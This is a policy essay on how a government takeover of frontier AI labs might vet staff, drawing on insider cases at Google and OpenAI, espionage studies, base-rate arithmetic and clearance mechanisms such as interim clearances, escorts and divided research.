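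Los Alamos kept its scientists behind a fence in the mountains and censored their mail, whereas frontier AI researchers live in large cities among friends who work for competitors. AI Frontiers quoted Dean Ball, then at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, predicting that top engineers told to move to rural North Dakota would join a startup instead. Sella Nevo, the lead author of a RAND report on securing model weights, told the same outlet that only small groups working directly on the most advanced models would need the strictest isolation. Fewer people would then have to live under wartime conditions, but algorithmic secrets would still be more widely held than the weights.

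Fermi and his colleagues also had few places to take their knowledge. Germany and Italy had driven many of them out, and the only large bomb project they could join was the American one, with its British and Canadian partners. When Rotblat left Los Alamos in late 1944, after learning that Germany was not close to a bomb, he returned to the University of Liverpool. A Chinese researcher shut out of an American AI project could go to Alibaba, DeepSeek or another company building similar models and use what they knew almost at once. A restriction like Qian's, which lasted five years, would matter more in AI than it did in rocketry. If the trend Aschenbrenner described continued, the methods a researcher knew at the start would be about 300 times less efficient than the newest ones by the end, though a good researcher would still learn the new ones quickly.

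Fuchs gave his Soviet contacts documents and explanations over several years, but the Soviet Union still had to build reactors and factories before it could test a bomb in 1949. A rival that received stolen model weights would need only enough computing power to run them. Stolen algorithmic secrets are closer to what Fuchs passed on, because the rival would still have to train a model with them.

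## Who has leaked secrets, and what vetting would have caught

Insider cases at AI companies are recent, and the courts have settled little about them. The two best-documented defendants, an engineer at Google and one at OpenAI, both held green cards during the alleged conduct. A clearance requirement would therefore have excluded both men, while a rule based on export law would have let them in.

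### Linwei Ding and Google

Linwei Ding, a Chinese national, came to the United States in 2010 for a master's degree and joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. He worked on the systems that link thousands of chips into supercomputers for training AI models. Prosecutors said he uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and May 2023, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted him on seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage requires the thief to know or intend that a foreign government will benefit.

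Judge Vince Chhabria threw out Ding's espionage convictions on 20 August, seven months after the verdict, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He wrote that no rational jury could be sure that Ding knew or intended, while copying the files, that "his actions would benefit the Chinese government", as quoted in Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. The trade secret convictions stand. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a day less than 12 months in prison, above the standard range of zero to six months, and called the theft systematic and brazen.

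Ding is appealing. The State Department has meanwhile sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (Hess, 2026) puts the number of sanctioned entities at five. The department can impose sanctions without convincing a jury, so they don't restore what the judge removed. The courts have so far established that Ding stole from Google, but not that he did it for the Chinese state.

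A background check in 2019, three years before the first known upload, would have found a Chinese graduate of an American university who had held several jobs in Silicon Valley. By about June 2022 he was discussing a job as chief technology officer of a Chinese startup, and in 2023 he founded his own company in China. He did not tell Google about either. Late in 2023, after the uploads had ended, he applied to a Chinese government program that recruits technical talent.

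If Ding had become a citizen and held a clearance in 2022, he would have had to report his foreign travel and business interests, and continuous vetting might have picked up the trips. But someone who hides a company from his employer would probably hide it from a security officer too. Ding had an intern use his Google badge so that he seemed to be in the office while he was in China. According to the original indictment, he also pasted text from Google's files into a notes application and converted the notes to PDFs before uploading them, which helped him avoid detection. Comparing badge records with travel records, or monitoring more closely what left the company's laptops, would have had a better chance of exposing him than interviews with his former neighbors.

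### The recorder at OpenAI

Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi citizen who worked as an engineer on OpenAI's product team, has pleaded not guilty to one count of intercepting oral communications and has not been tried. According to National Herald's *US charges OpenAI engineer over alleged attempt to record confidential meetings*, the criminal complaint alleges that around 28 September 2026 he hid an audio recorder, wrapped in toilet paper, behind a television in an executive conference room he had no permission to enter. OpenAI staff found it two days later. Cameras allegedly showed him looking behind the television on 5 October, and the same day security staff found a similar device in a bag he had left unattended. The FBI arrested him on 9 October.

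Prosecutors first presented the case as a possible national security matter. They told the court that a member of the Saudi royal family had tried several times to recruit Alfozan for an AI project, according to The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*. When the royal wrote that Saudi Arabia needed him more than the United States did, Alfozan replied "100", a common way to agree. He had also bought a one-way ticket to Riyadh for 12 October. Investigators reported that he had opened a folder called "Saudi Gov Docs" and searched an internal OpenAI tool for meetings with a Saudi ministry and the state AI company Humain, according to UA.News' *US court keeps former OpenAI engineer Alfozan in custody*, which cited Fortune.

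Some of this could have an innocent explanation. Prosecutors stressed that a Saudi military official had paid for the flight that took Alfozan's wife and baby out of the country the day after his arrest. The defense replied that the official is the wife's brother-in-law and that she left because of a visa problem, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 窃听案进入抗辩阶段*, a Chinese report that drew on the Wall Street Journal.

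By mid-November prosecutors had told the court they knew of no evidence that Alfozan had engaged in espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government. On 24 November Judge Alex Tse, who had refused bail in October, released him on a $1 million bond. "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," Tse said, according to Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’*. At the same hearing a prosecutor said investigators had recovered 540 recordings from one of Alfozan's devices, dozens of them allegedly of OpenAI meetings, and had found trade-secret material on his computer. Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), citing CNBC, reports that prosecutors say their investigation is unfinished. The court has set the trial for 20 January 2027, though the defense plans to ask for a delay.

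Alfozan's history before 2026 would have reassured most investigators. He had lived in the United States for about 15 years and had held a green card since 2020. The National's *OpenAI employee and Saudi suspect ‘came to the US with a dream’* (2026) lists a degree from MIT, a master's from Berkeley and internships at Meta, Microsoft and SAP. A clearance investigation would have asked about foreign contacts, so it might have turned up the officer in his wife's family, and also the royal acquaintance if they were already in touch and Alfozan disclosed it. Adjudicators could have refused him because of these contacts, but they would then have to refuse many honest people with similar families. He had a naturalization interview scheduled for 6 November, so the citizenship rule might soon have stopped excluding him.

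If the allegations are true, a search of the room and a camera exposed him, and the plan did not require access to the company's most sensitive files. OpenAI said it had no sign that he had improperly accessed model weights, source code or customer data.

### The campaign after the arrest

Officials and activists drew conclusions from the arrest well before the court did. FBI director Kash Patel said the device was meant to capture discussions of OpenAI's superintelligence technology. Jay Clayton, who heads the White House's Super Intelligence Force, cited the case as evidence of "the lengths that people will go to" in trying to displace American leadership. Asianet Newsable noted that he did not call it state-sponsored.

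Amy Kremer, who chairs Humans First, a group that campaigns for democratic oversight of AI, went further, warning that foreign nationals at AI companies could expose sensitive information, according to Mint. She is right that a rival can learn a lot from a lab's plans and partners without stealing a model. Her case against foreign staff is weaker because it relies on a few incidents in an industry that employs thousands of foreign researchers. The report that carried her warning also described Ding as stealing to benefit China, without mentioning the August ruling. William Pernik, one of Alfozan's lawyers, objected that "where someone was born is not evidence of anything". He is right as a principle of criminal law, but clearance rules do treat foreign ties as evidence, so it is more useful to ask how much evidence they provide.

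### Insiders without a foreign government, and citizens with one

Some insiders steal for a domestic competitor. In August 2025 xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, alleging that he had copied confidential files about its Grok models before taking a job at OpenAI. The company also claimed that he had sold about $7 million of its stock and later admitted taking files. These are one side's claims, but even if they are all true, a clearance investigation would probably have found nothing. It looks for foreign influence, debt and dishonesty in a person's past, and can't easily predict that an engineer will take files to a competitor.

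A Saudi spying case at Twitter shows that a citizenship rule does little to stop someone who spies for money. In 2019 the Justice Department charged two former Twitter employees with gathering data on critics of the Saudi government. One of them, Ahmad Abouammo, was an American citizen who allegedly received more than $300,000 and an expensive watch, according to RTV Slovenija's *ZDA nekdanja zaposlena pri Twitterju obtožujejo vohunjenja za Savdsko Arabijo*. The US Department of Justice's *United States v. Ahmad Abouammo* records that in 2022 a jury found him guilty of acting as a foreign agent and of money laundering, among other counts, and acquitted him on five fraud charges. The other, Ali Alzabarah, a Saudi, allegedly looked up more than 6,000 accounts. He flew out of the country in December 2015 after Twitter confronted him, and prosecutors in the OpenAI case cited the Twitter case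 as a precedent for flight.

Requiring citizenship would have excluded Alzabarah but not Abouammo. Checking Abouammo's bank records might eventually have caught him, although some of the money went first to an account in Lebanon.

### What the studies of spies can and cannot show

Single cases can't show whether foreign researchers are riskier than American ones. The best-known collection of cases is Katherine Herbig's 2017 study *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans*, from the Defense Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC), a Pentagon research office. It covers 209 American citizens between 1947 and 2015 who were convicted of espionage or related crimes or, in some cases, escaped trial, for example by defecting.

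Herbig's 2008 edition describes the group who began spying after 1990. Two thirds of them volunteered, and 80 percent received no payment. They were more likely than earlier spies to have foreign ties and to act from divided loyalties. About a third were naturalized citizens, who made up only some 6 percent of American citizens at the time. This is the strongest statistical support for looking closely at foreign ties. But the group contained only a few dozen people, while the country had many millions of naturalized citizens. Naturalized Americans may also be more likely to hold jobs that foreign intelligence services target, such as those needing a foreign language, and investigators may watch them more closely.

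In the post-1990 group, 37 percent had no clearance, so nearly two thirds had passed a clearance investigation. This shows that a clearance is weak proof of loyalty, but not that investigations are useless, since people with clearances have more secrets to sell and nobody can count the spies whom investigators turned away. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer born in Wisconsin, sold secrets to Moscow from 1985 to 1994 and passed two polygraph tests during that time.

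The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, keeps a list of Chinese espionage against the United States since 2000. The 2023 edition contains 224 publicly reported incidents, excluding the smuggling of controlled goods and more than 1,200 intellectual property lawsuits. The people involved worked for the Chinese military or government in 49 percent of the incidents and were private Chinese citizens in 41 percent. In the other 10 percent they were not Chinese, and were usually Americans whom Chinese officials had recruited. Vetting a lab's staff would not have stopped most of the 46 percent of incidents that involved hacking, because the hackers were in China.

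| Collection | Period | Who or what it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| PERSEREC, 2017 edition | 1947–2015 | 209 American citizens who spied | All non-citizens |
| CSIS, 2023 edition | 2000–2023 | 224 reported incidents of Chinese espionage | Other countries' spies, smuggling, civil lawsuits |

Neither collection can give the risk per foreign researcher. PERSEREC leaves out the people a citizenship rule would exclude. CSIS includes them but does not count the Chinese citizens who worked in American laboratories and stole nothing.

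Both lists also include only spies who were detected, so they probably overrepresent careless people and groups that investigators already suspected. The Justice Department ran the China Initiative from 2018 to 2022 to find economic espionage. MIT Technology Review counted about 150 defendants in 2021, nearly 90 percent of them of Chinese heritage, and found that only about a quarter had pleaded guilty or been found guilty. Investigating one group more heavily produces more charges against it, whatever its true rate of spying.

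In 2013 the Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure, a British government agency, examined about 120 cases of insiders who had abused their access. Only 6 percent had joined intending to do so, and 76 percent had acted on their own initiative after they were hired. A pre-employment check would therefore have had little to find in most of these cases.

### Pressure on people with clean records

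Advocates of excluding Chinese nationals answer, as the Republican senators did in their letter to Wright, that Beijing can compel even a researcher with a clean past. Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute made the strongest version of this argument in testimony to a House committee, *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology* (2026). He cited Article 7 of China's 2017 National Intelligence Law, which requires citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work. He argued that the law leaves Chinese researchers in American labs "little choice but to comply", and that a lab's secrets are only as safe as its least trustworthy researcher.

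Mahmood's main example of a compromised insider was Ding, but the judge overturned Ding's espionage convictions four months after the testimony. Mahmood also concluded from MacroPolo's 38 percent figure that the vast majority of those researchers were probably Chinese nationals. That figure is based on where conference authors earned their first degrees, and many with Chinese degrees may have become Americans. Kaushik drew a more cautious conclusion from the same law, telling senators that research security cannot mean targeting people by ethnicity.

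Scholars of Chinese law disagree about how far Article 7 reaches. Jeremy Daum of Yale's Paul Tsai China Center has argued that readers give its wording too much weight. The article tells citizens to cooperate "in accordance with law", and Article 8 requires intelligence work to respect citizens' rights. Donald Clarke, a law professor at George Washington University, criticized similar reassurances from lawyers for Huawei, arguing that limits on the state mean little when no court will enforce them. Daum also thinks the text matters less than the party's power to pressure people, whether or not a law permits it.

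That power still reaches researchers who become U.S. citizens. In 2017, agents working for China flew a man's elderly father to New Jersey to press him to return home, as a federal trial in Brooklyn showed in 2023. The man was a former official whom Beijing accused of corruption, so the case isn't evidence of technology theft, but the method would work on a researcher. Because China doesn't recognize dual nationality, Article 7 formally stops applying to a researcher who settles in the United States and becomes a citizen, but her parents in Shanghai remain just as exposed.

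The risk of coercion is a better reason to ask about relatives than about citizenship. A Chinese national whose parents and siblings all live in California may be harder to threaten than a naturalized American whose family still lives in China, but only the American can apply for a clearance. Adjudicators can weigh family ties under Guideline B, but they can't measure how someone would respond to a threat.

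Foreign intelligence services can also recruit people without coercing them. Jinchao Wei, a Navy sailor born in China, was applying for American citizenship when a Chinese intelligence officer approached him in 2022. He became a citizen, held a clearance, and sold the officer manuals for his ship's systems for several thousand dollars. A jury convicted him of espionage in 2025, and the evidence suggested he did it for money rather than because of threats.

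Vetting also does not stop companies from copying a model's abilities without an insider's help. Mahmood described Chinese companies that do this by asking a model millions of questions through fake accounts and training their own models on the answers, a method called distillation. Anthropic attributed more than 16 million such exchanges to about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

### Two agents among a thousand staff

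When foreign agents are rare, even good checks can flag mostly innocent people. Suppose two of a lab's 1,000 staff work for a foreign government, and the checks catch half of all agents and wrongly flag 5 percent of everyone else. They flag one agent and about 50 innocent people, so a flagged person has about a 2 percent chance of being an agent. The other agent is among the roughly 949 people who pass.

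The numbers are invented, since nobody knows how many agents work at any lab, but the pattern survives most changes to them.

| Assumption, per 1,000 staff | Agents | Agents caught | Innocent staff wrongly flagged | People flagged | Agents who pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 2 | 50% | 5% | 51 | 1 |
| Rushed checks | 2 | 25% | 5% | 50 | 1.5 |
| Stricter checks | 2 | 80% | 16% | 161 | 0.4 |
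| Ten times as many agents | 20 | 50% | 5% | 59 | 10 |

The fractions are averages over many labs. Rushed checks flag almost as many people as the checks in the starting example, so a project could not tell from the number of refusals that its vetting had become worse. Stricter checks let fewer agents through but flag 160 innocent people. If agents were ten times as common, one flagged person in six would be an agent, and vetting would be much more useful.

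A panel of the National Academies, which advise the government on science, reached similar results in its 2003 report, *The Polygraph and Lie Detection*. It imagined 10,000 employees, ten of them spies, and a test more accurate than the panel thought real ones were likely to be. If the test were strict enough to catch eight of the spies, 1,606 people would fail. With a setting lenient enough to pass nearly all the innocent employees, only 41 people would fail, but eight of the ten spies would pass.

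If a slower, more careful second check caught 80 percent of the agents who reached it and wrongly flagged 5 percent of the innocent, it would reduce the 51 to about three people, each with a nearly one in four chance of being an agent. But this takes experienced investigators and time, and a project trying to clear a whole lab in a few months would lack both. The second check would also miss any agent who had passed the first.

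An adjudicator in a hurry can either refuse or approve all 51 applicants. Refusing them is easier, because any doubt counts against the applicant, but the project loses about 50 loyal people to stop one agent. Approving them all would keep the staff but make the check pointless.

The wrong flags would also fall more heavily on staff with close foreign ties. Suppose 400 of the 1,000 have such ties, and the checks wrongly flag 9.5 percent of them but only 2 percent of the other 600. The checks would still flag about 50 innocent people, 38 of them from the 400. Those 38 would lose access because of their families or friendships, and they are also the staff with the most contacts abroad who could offer them work.

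## Ways to let staff work before they are cleared

Waiting for full investigations would keep researchers off classified work for about eight months, and rushed checks would catch fewer foreign agents. Agencies and contractors already have ways to let people start sooner. Some let citizens begin after partial checks. Others give non-citizens narrow access, pair them with a cleared colleague, or keep them on unclassified research. Most of these arrangements suit projects where only a few people lack a clearance, but at a frontier lab almost everyone would start without one.

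### Interim clearances

Executive Order 12968 allows temporary eligibility in exceptional circumstances, when someone must start work before the investigation ends. SEAD 8, a 2020 directive from the director of national intelligence, sets common rules for it. Contractors call this an interim clearance, which is fairly routine for them because DCSA considers every applicant a cleared company submits for one. DCSA staff read the applicant's Standard Form 86, check fingerprints against FBI records and confirm citizenship. If they find nothing questionable, an interim Secret clearance often arrives within weeks. An interim Top Secret clearance needs more record checks and takes longer. The AI tools DCSA is adopting would probably help most at this stage, since the work is mainly comparing a form with databases.

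An interim Secret clearance doesn't cover nuclear weapons data, compartmented intelligence or special access programs, which are projects with their own lists of approved people, even when the material is marked Secret. Officials might well run a nationalized AI project as a special access program, in which case people with interim clearances could work on it only if its rules admitted them. Agencies also don't have to accept an interim clearance granted by another agency, so staff paid by the Pentagon might be unable to use computers hosted by the Energy Department.

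Interim clearances would most help citizens with simple files. A reviewer cannot tell from the form alone how close an applicant is to her parents in Shanghai, so the reviewer would probably wait for the full investigation. Applicants cannot appeal if DCSA denies them an interim clearance.

Suppose 400 of a lab's 1,000 researchers are non-citizens and a tenth of the 600 citizens refuse to apply. If the other 540 all wait eight months, the project loses about 4,300 person-months of classified work. If 60 percent of them get interim clearances after one month, the loss falls to about 2,050. If only 30 percent do, the loss is about 3,200. Nobody knows which rate is more realistic for a staff with so many foreign friends and relatives, and neither rate reduces the time the 400 non-citizens lose.

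The recorded harm from interim clearances is mostly that unsuitable people got in. In 2017 Dan Payne, who ran the Pentagon agency that then supervised contractors' clearances, said he was withdrawing interim clearances every week, including from people he described as murderers and rapists. By the agency's count, 165 of the 486 contractor employees who failed to get a clearance in one year had already held an interim one, so the quick check had passed about a third of the people the full process rejected. Payne did not say that any of them were spies. A spy with a clean record might pass both checks, but the full investigation at least offers a chance to hear concerns from a former colleague.

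A second failure occurs when officials stop pressing for a final decision. Rob Porter, who controlled the papers that reached President Trump, worked on an interim clearance for about a year. Two former wives had told the FBI in early 2017 that he had abused them, which he denied. The FBI sent the White House its first findings that March and a fuller report in July, but Porter kept his job and his access until the accusations became public in February 2018. Once someone is useful, a manager has little reason to press for a decision that might remove them. A lab's managers would have even less reason to do so for the person running their largest training run.

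On 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, Trump ordered immediate interim clearances for White House staff on a list from his counsel, to clear a backlog. The clearances were at Top Secret level with access to compartmented intelligence, lasted up to six months, and did not require even the usual first checks. The order applied only to the president's own offices, but it suggests that a president could admit a lab's U.S. citizen staff on the day of a takeover if he accepted the risk. Contractors' Top Secret cases average 243 days, so a six-month clearance would expire about two months before the typical researcher got a final decision.

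### Limited Access Authorizations

Non-citizens cannot have interim clearances, and a Limited Access Authorization comes no faster than a full clearance because it requires the same investigation as a Top Secret clearance. Even at Secret level, it excludes material on codes and encryption and anything another government gave the United States in confidence. Pentagon rules also require a cleared citizen to control the place where the holder handles classified material.

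NISPOM reserves these authorizations for rare circumstances, and the government publishes no regular count, so any figure for a lab is a rough guess. The releasability ceiling excludes Chinese nationals. If they make up between a third and three fifths of the 400 non-citizens, 160 to 270 people remain. If a quarter of those have ten years of history that investigators can examine, and skills that no available citizen has, the lab could justify about 40 to 70 applications. The one-quarter share is an assumption with no data behind it, and it is probably too high.

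The authorization would be most useful for the few people whose teams could not work without them, but only if officials classified some of the project's central work as Secret instead of Top Secret.

### Clearances from allied governments

The United States has agreements with Britain, Canada and Australia under which each side protects the other's classified information. An American official can accept an allied government's written assurance that one of its citizens holds a clearance, without a second investigation, and then release information that officials have approved for that country. Export law has a similar provision. According to Just Security, one section of the rules on military technology permits certain transfers if the recipient organization relies on its own government's clearance of the employee or screens the employee for substantive contacts with countries of concern.

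Few AI researchers already hold a clearance from an allied country, so their home governments would have to vet them. This would be simplest for British staff in London. Britain normally expects applicants to have lived there for several years, so a British researcher who has spent the last decade in California would be hard for British investigators to vet, just as a recent arrival from Hefei is hard for American investigators to vet.

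The arrangement would also cover few people in the American offices. In CSET's study of leading researchers, 10 of the 152 who were born or educated abroad came from the United Kingdom. Canada and Australia were outside the four largest groups, so each accounted for at most nine. Together the three countries made up no more than 18 percent, which would be about 75 of the 400 non-citizens, and the true number is probably well below that. The share would be much higher at Google DeepMind in London.

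A project that accepts an ally's assurance about a researcher risks relying on the ally's mistakes, as the Manhattan Project did with Klaus Fuchs, a Soviet spy whom Britain had cleared. A modern agreement could require each government to share the evidence behind its assurances, but that would bring back part of the delay the agreement was meant to avoid.

### Fast naturalization

A 1980s addition to immigration law allows people who have made an extraordinary contribution to national security, or to American intelligence work, to become citizens without the usual years of residence. Intelligence, justice and immigration officials must agree on each case, and the applicant must have lived in the United States for at least a year. The law allows only five such naturalizations a year, so naturalizing the 400 non-citizens in the example would take 80 years. The applicant must also have already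 made the contribution, so a researcher could not qualify based on her future work for the project.

Congress could raise the cap, and a past military program shows how a larger program might work and how it might fail. From 2009 the armed forces recruited immigrants with medical or language skills and offered them citizenship within months of enlisting. About 10,000 people joined. In 2016 the Pentagon stopped taking recruits because it could not vet them fast enough, and thousands who had already signed contracts were left waiting, some until their visas ran out. A similar program for AI researchers would shift the delay from immigration processing to the clearance investigation, since a new citizen could apply for a clearance at once but an adjudicator would still have to assess her relatives abroad.

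### Cleared escorts

Uncleared people routinely enter secure buildings with an escort, who watches them and keeps classified papers out of their sight. At a lab, an escorted foreign engineer could repair a cluster's cooling or networking, or fix a program using an error report from which a cleared colleague had removed sensitive details. She could not study the results of a classified training run, because having an escort does not give a visitor permission to see secrets.

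Microsoft's escorts often understood less than the engineers they escorted. In July 2025 ProPublica reported that for about a decade the company had used engineers in China to help maintain Pentagon cloud systems holding sensitive but unclassified data. American "digital escorts" with clearances received the engineers' instructions and entered the commands. Many had little coding experience, and one job advertisement offered pay from $18 an hour. One escort told ProPublica that the escorts could not tell whether a command was malicious. Microsoft said that the escorts were trained and that its foreign engineers had no direct access to customer data.

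Within days the company stopped using engineers in China for Pentagon work, and Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered a review. ProPublica did not report any theft through the arrangement, but escorts who could not understand the commands probably would not have noticed one.

The escorts at a frontier lab would have to be researchers themselves, because they would need to understand the work. If one escort could supervise four people, 400 non-citizens would need 100 escorts. That is almost a third of the 324 citizens who would hold interim clearances after a month in the more optimistic case above, so escorting would take up much of the time of the project's scarcest staff. Supervision also gets harder as models write more of the code, because an engineer can then submit far more than a supervisor can read.

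### Graded vetting under a technology control plan

A technology control plan bases the depth of vetting on what an employee could damage. Just Security proposed three levels for frontier labs. Most staff would need only a check of their immigration status and of government lists of restricted people. Employees who query unreleased models, or test whether a model can help with chemical, biological, nuclear or cyber weapons, would face closer review of their travel, business ties and continuing contacts in countries of concern. The few who could move raw weights or switch off a model's safeguards would fill in a detailed questionnaire, undergo a review based on the government's clearance guidelines, and remain under continuous vetting.

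The proposal adds logging of what staff type into internal models and what the models return. In most industries a company can record who opened a controlled file, but that record would miss controlled information that a model produced and no file contained. Logs of model use would help investigators reconstruct a theft, but only if it went through the model. They would not have recorded Linwei Ding pasting text into a notes application. The logs would also be valuable themselves, because a record of every question a lab's researchers asked would reveal much of its unpublished research.

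Some foreign staff would still need export licenses. Exceptions cover partner countries but not Chinese nationals, and the government's policy is to deny licenses for them under the rules on military technical data. Just Security proposes keeping them out of tests designed to draw weapons information from a model and letting them use models otherwise. This exclusion would be much narrower than the one Anthropic's foreign staff faced in June 2026.

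A lab can start all this before any takeover. The light checks could take days, and the closer ones probably weeks. The first obstacle is California's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act. If a lab hires an outside firm to investigate an employee's background, it must disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry, get written permission, and let the employee request a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told senators that companies can't run foreign-influence checks under these rules, because an employee under suspicion would read the counterintelligence assessment. Just Security suggested that Congress override the state procedures for a defined set of sensitive AI jobs and leave the rest of the law in place.

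A second obstacle is that federal law generally bars employers from treating green-card holders worse than citizens in hiring and firing unless a law, an executive order or a government contract requires it. In 2023 General Motors paid $365,000 to settle claims that its export checks had placed unnecessary burdens on non-citizen workers. A lab that moved green-card holders off sensitive work because it expected a takeover could face a similar claim. The lab could lawfully exclude them once it had a government contract that required citizenship.

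A control plan governs access to proprietary and export-controlled technology, but its main weakness is that no company policy can authorize anyone to see classified information. Graded vetting could reduce the need for classification, or protect the research that stays unclassified.

### Dividing the research

The project could also classify part of the research and let non-citizens work on the rest. Lawrence Livermore, one of the nuclear weapons laboratories, has an open campus outside its security fence where visitors without clearances can work with its scientists. An AI project might classify its newest training methods and the weights of unreleased models, but leave released models, software tools and much work on computing efficiency unclassified. Staff on the unclassified work would not need clearances, so they could start as soon as officials decided what to classify.

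Splitting the lab into a classified side and an open side would separate many colleagues. If 600 of 1,000 researchers worked on the classified side and 400 on the open side, and people had previously worked together at random, the split would separate 48 percent of all working pairs. Real collaborations cluster in teams, so a carefully drawn split would separate fewer. But at a lab where 40 percent of researchers are non-citizens, nearly every team of ten has some, and keeping teams whole would mean keeping many cleared citizens on open work.

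Cleared staff could read everything the open teams produced but could not share their own results, so the open teams would repeat experiments that their former colleagues already knew would fail. Ambitious people would also learn to expect that if an open researcher discovered something important, officials might classify it and she would lose access to her own work, as David Bohm did at Berkeley.

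Divisions between restricted and unrestricted work also break down when staff need each other's results. J. Reece Roth, a plasma physicist at the University of Tennessee, led an Air Force project on military drones in which an American graduate student was to handle the restricted data and a Chinese student the unrestricted work. The Chinese student also saw restricted reports. A jury convicted Roth in 2008 of violating arms export law, and he received a four-year prison sentence. His project had only a handful of people, while a lab would have to maintain the same division among hundreds who share code and computers and eat lunch together.

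### What the government has offered

Section 4(c) of Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* of 5 June 2026 gives the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the director of national intelligence and the National Security Agency 120 days to develop partnerships with willing AI companies. The partnerships "may include" help with vetting staff, shared intelligence on threats and joint security research. The deadline fell on 3 October, but agencies could meet it without vetting anyone, and it is not publicly known whether they have checked any lab employees under the provision.

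If they did, the help could solve the California problem, because the government would keep the counterintelligence file and give the lab only a recommendation on access, as Just Security envisaged. However, someone denied a clearance can ask for the reasons and appeal, and the memorandum provides no such process for a researcher whom the government quietly advises a lab to keep away from its weights.

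The second measure is a reserve of AI experts from outside government. The memorandum told the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's personnel agency, to begin setting it up within the same 120 days. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) pointed out that the memorandum does not explain how the reserve would work, or whether joining would become an informal condition of doing business with the Pentagon.

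OPM put up a draft recruitment page for a volunteer reserve on 1 December and soon took it down, according to Dagens' *Trump team accidentally leaks website for DOGE style AI emergency* (2026), which relayed a Washington Sun report. A spokesperson said staff had published it by mistake. Volunteers would keep their ordinary jobs, advise the Defense Department in emergencies and stay out of matters involving their employers. They would need to be US citizens with security clearances, so the reserve would not help people still waiting for clearance. They would probably also become special government employees, a status that normally limits work to 130 days a year, which suits a crisis team better than a research project.

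A reserve could still shorten the wait if the government cleared its members in advance. LawAI recommended a version with pay, regular joint exercises and the kind of job protection military reservists have. It also urged agencies to use more interim clearances and to keep outside experts on retainer under existing contracts. A few hundred cleared reservists spread across the labs could run the most sensitive systems on the first day of a takeover and begin training cleared teams. But the draft page appears to assume that applicants already have clearances, which few frontier researchers have.

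OPM's record with a similar program suggests that building the reserve would take time. In December 2025 OPM launched Tech Force, which recruits early-career technologists for two-year government jobs, with a goal of 1,000 people in the first group. By May it had hired roughly 200 people, but only ten had started work. About 500 had started by the program's first anniversary, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers*. Waiving hiring limits does not remove the delay. The cyber defense agency CISA waived them, yet Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin thought finding about 600 more people could take a year, as IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left* (2026) reported.

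Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, introduced a bill on 29 September 2026 that would require some AI companies to tell the Pentagon how they vet people, control access and protect model weights. According to The Vanguard USA (2026), the bill, S. 5601, would cover companies that have at least $100 million in Pentagon AI contracts and either spent at least $1 billion on AI research over three years or use a model from a company that did. They would have to recertify the information every 90 days and report any acute national security risk within 72 hours.

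The bill also calls for voluntary guidance on reducing the risk from insiders. The reports would be more useful in a takeover, because the government could see from them which labs already know their staff well. The Pentagon would have 180 days after enactment to write the regulations, so they would be ready in mid-2027 at the earliest. If the bill does not become law before the current Congress ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

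### A phased absorption

None of these arrangements covers a whole lab, and the ones that start fastest either exclude non-citizens or keep them away from classified results.

| Arrangement | Whom it could cover | Time before work starts | How it has failed or could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim clearance | Citizens with simple backgrounds | Weeks, or immediately by presidential order | Admits people whom the full investigation rejects |
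| Limited Access Authorization | A few non-citizens with rare skills, almost no Chinese nationals | Probably eight months or more | Stops at Secret |
| Allied clearance | British, Canadian and Australian citizens | Weeks if already cleared, otherwise months | Repeats an ally's mistakes, as with Fuchs |
| Fast naturalization | Five people a year | Unclear, followed by a clearance | Cap far too low |
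| Cleared escort | Non-citizens doing maintenance or support | Once enough skilled escorts are cleared | Escorts who can't judge the work, as at Microsoft |
| Graded vetting | All staff, for unclassified work | Days to weeks | Gives no right to classified information |
| Divided research | All uncleared staff | As soon as officials draw the line | Splits teams and leaves the open side behind |
| Outside reserve | Citizens who already have clearances | Not yet operating | Too few members and too few days |

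The government could combine them by classifying a lab's work in stages, as people become able to do it. The obvious objection is that foreign staff would keep access to some valuable methods for months longer. But they would already know those methods, so removing them at once would protect only later discoveries. A gradual transfer would cost most if a breakthrough came during it. Officials could reduce that risk by moving the newest work first, in this order:

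1. Before the takeover, the lab sorts its staff by citizenship as well as by export status, so that green-card holders do not come as a surprise. It introduces graded vetting and logging. The government awards a small classified contract, which lets it sponsor the company's clearance and clear the managers who must have one.
2. On the first day, officials classify the weights of unreleased models and the newest training methods, and publish a clear description of what stays open. The lab promises its uncleared staff continued pay and work on the open side.
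3. In the first month, citizens with simple files receive interim clearances. Adjudicators start with the people who run training and guard the weights, and the project gives each interim clearance an end date that managers cannot extend by themselves.
4. For the next two or three months, foreign researchers hand over their part of the classified work. They may tell cleared colleagues everything they know, though the colleagues may not tell them what happens to it afterwards.
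5. Between the second and eighth months, the rest of the sensitive research moves behind the fence team by team, once enough of each team has been cleared to run it. The project applies for Limited Access Authorizations and allied assurances for the people it cannot replace.
6. From about the eighth month, final decisions replace the interim clearances, and anyone refused moves to open work. Officials then compare what the closed teams have lost with what the open teams still produce, and decide whether to move the line.

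## Whether exclusion would leak more than it protects

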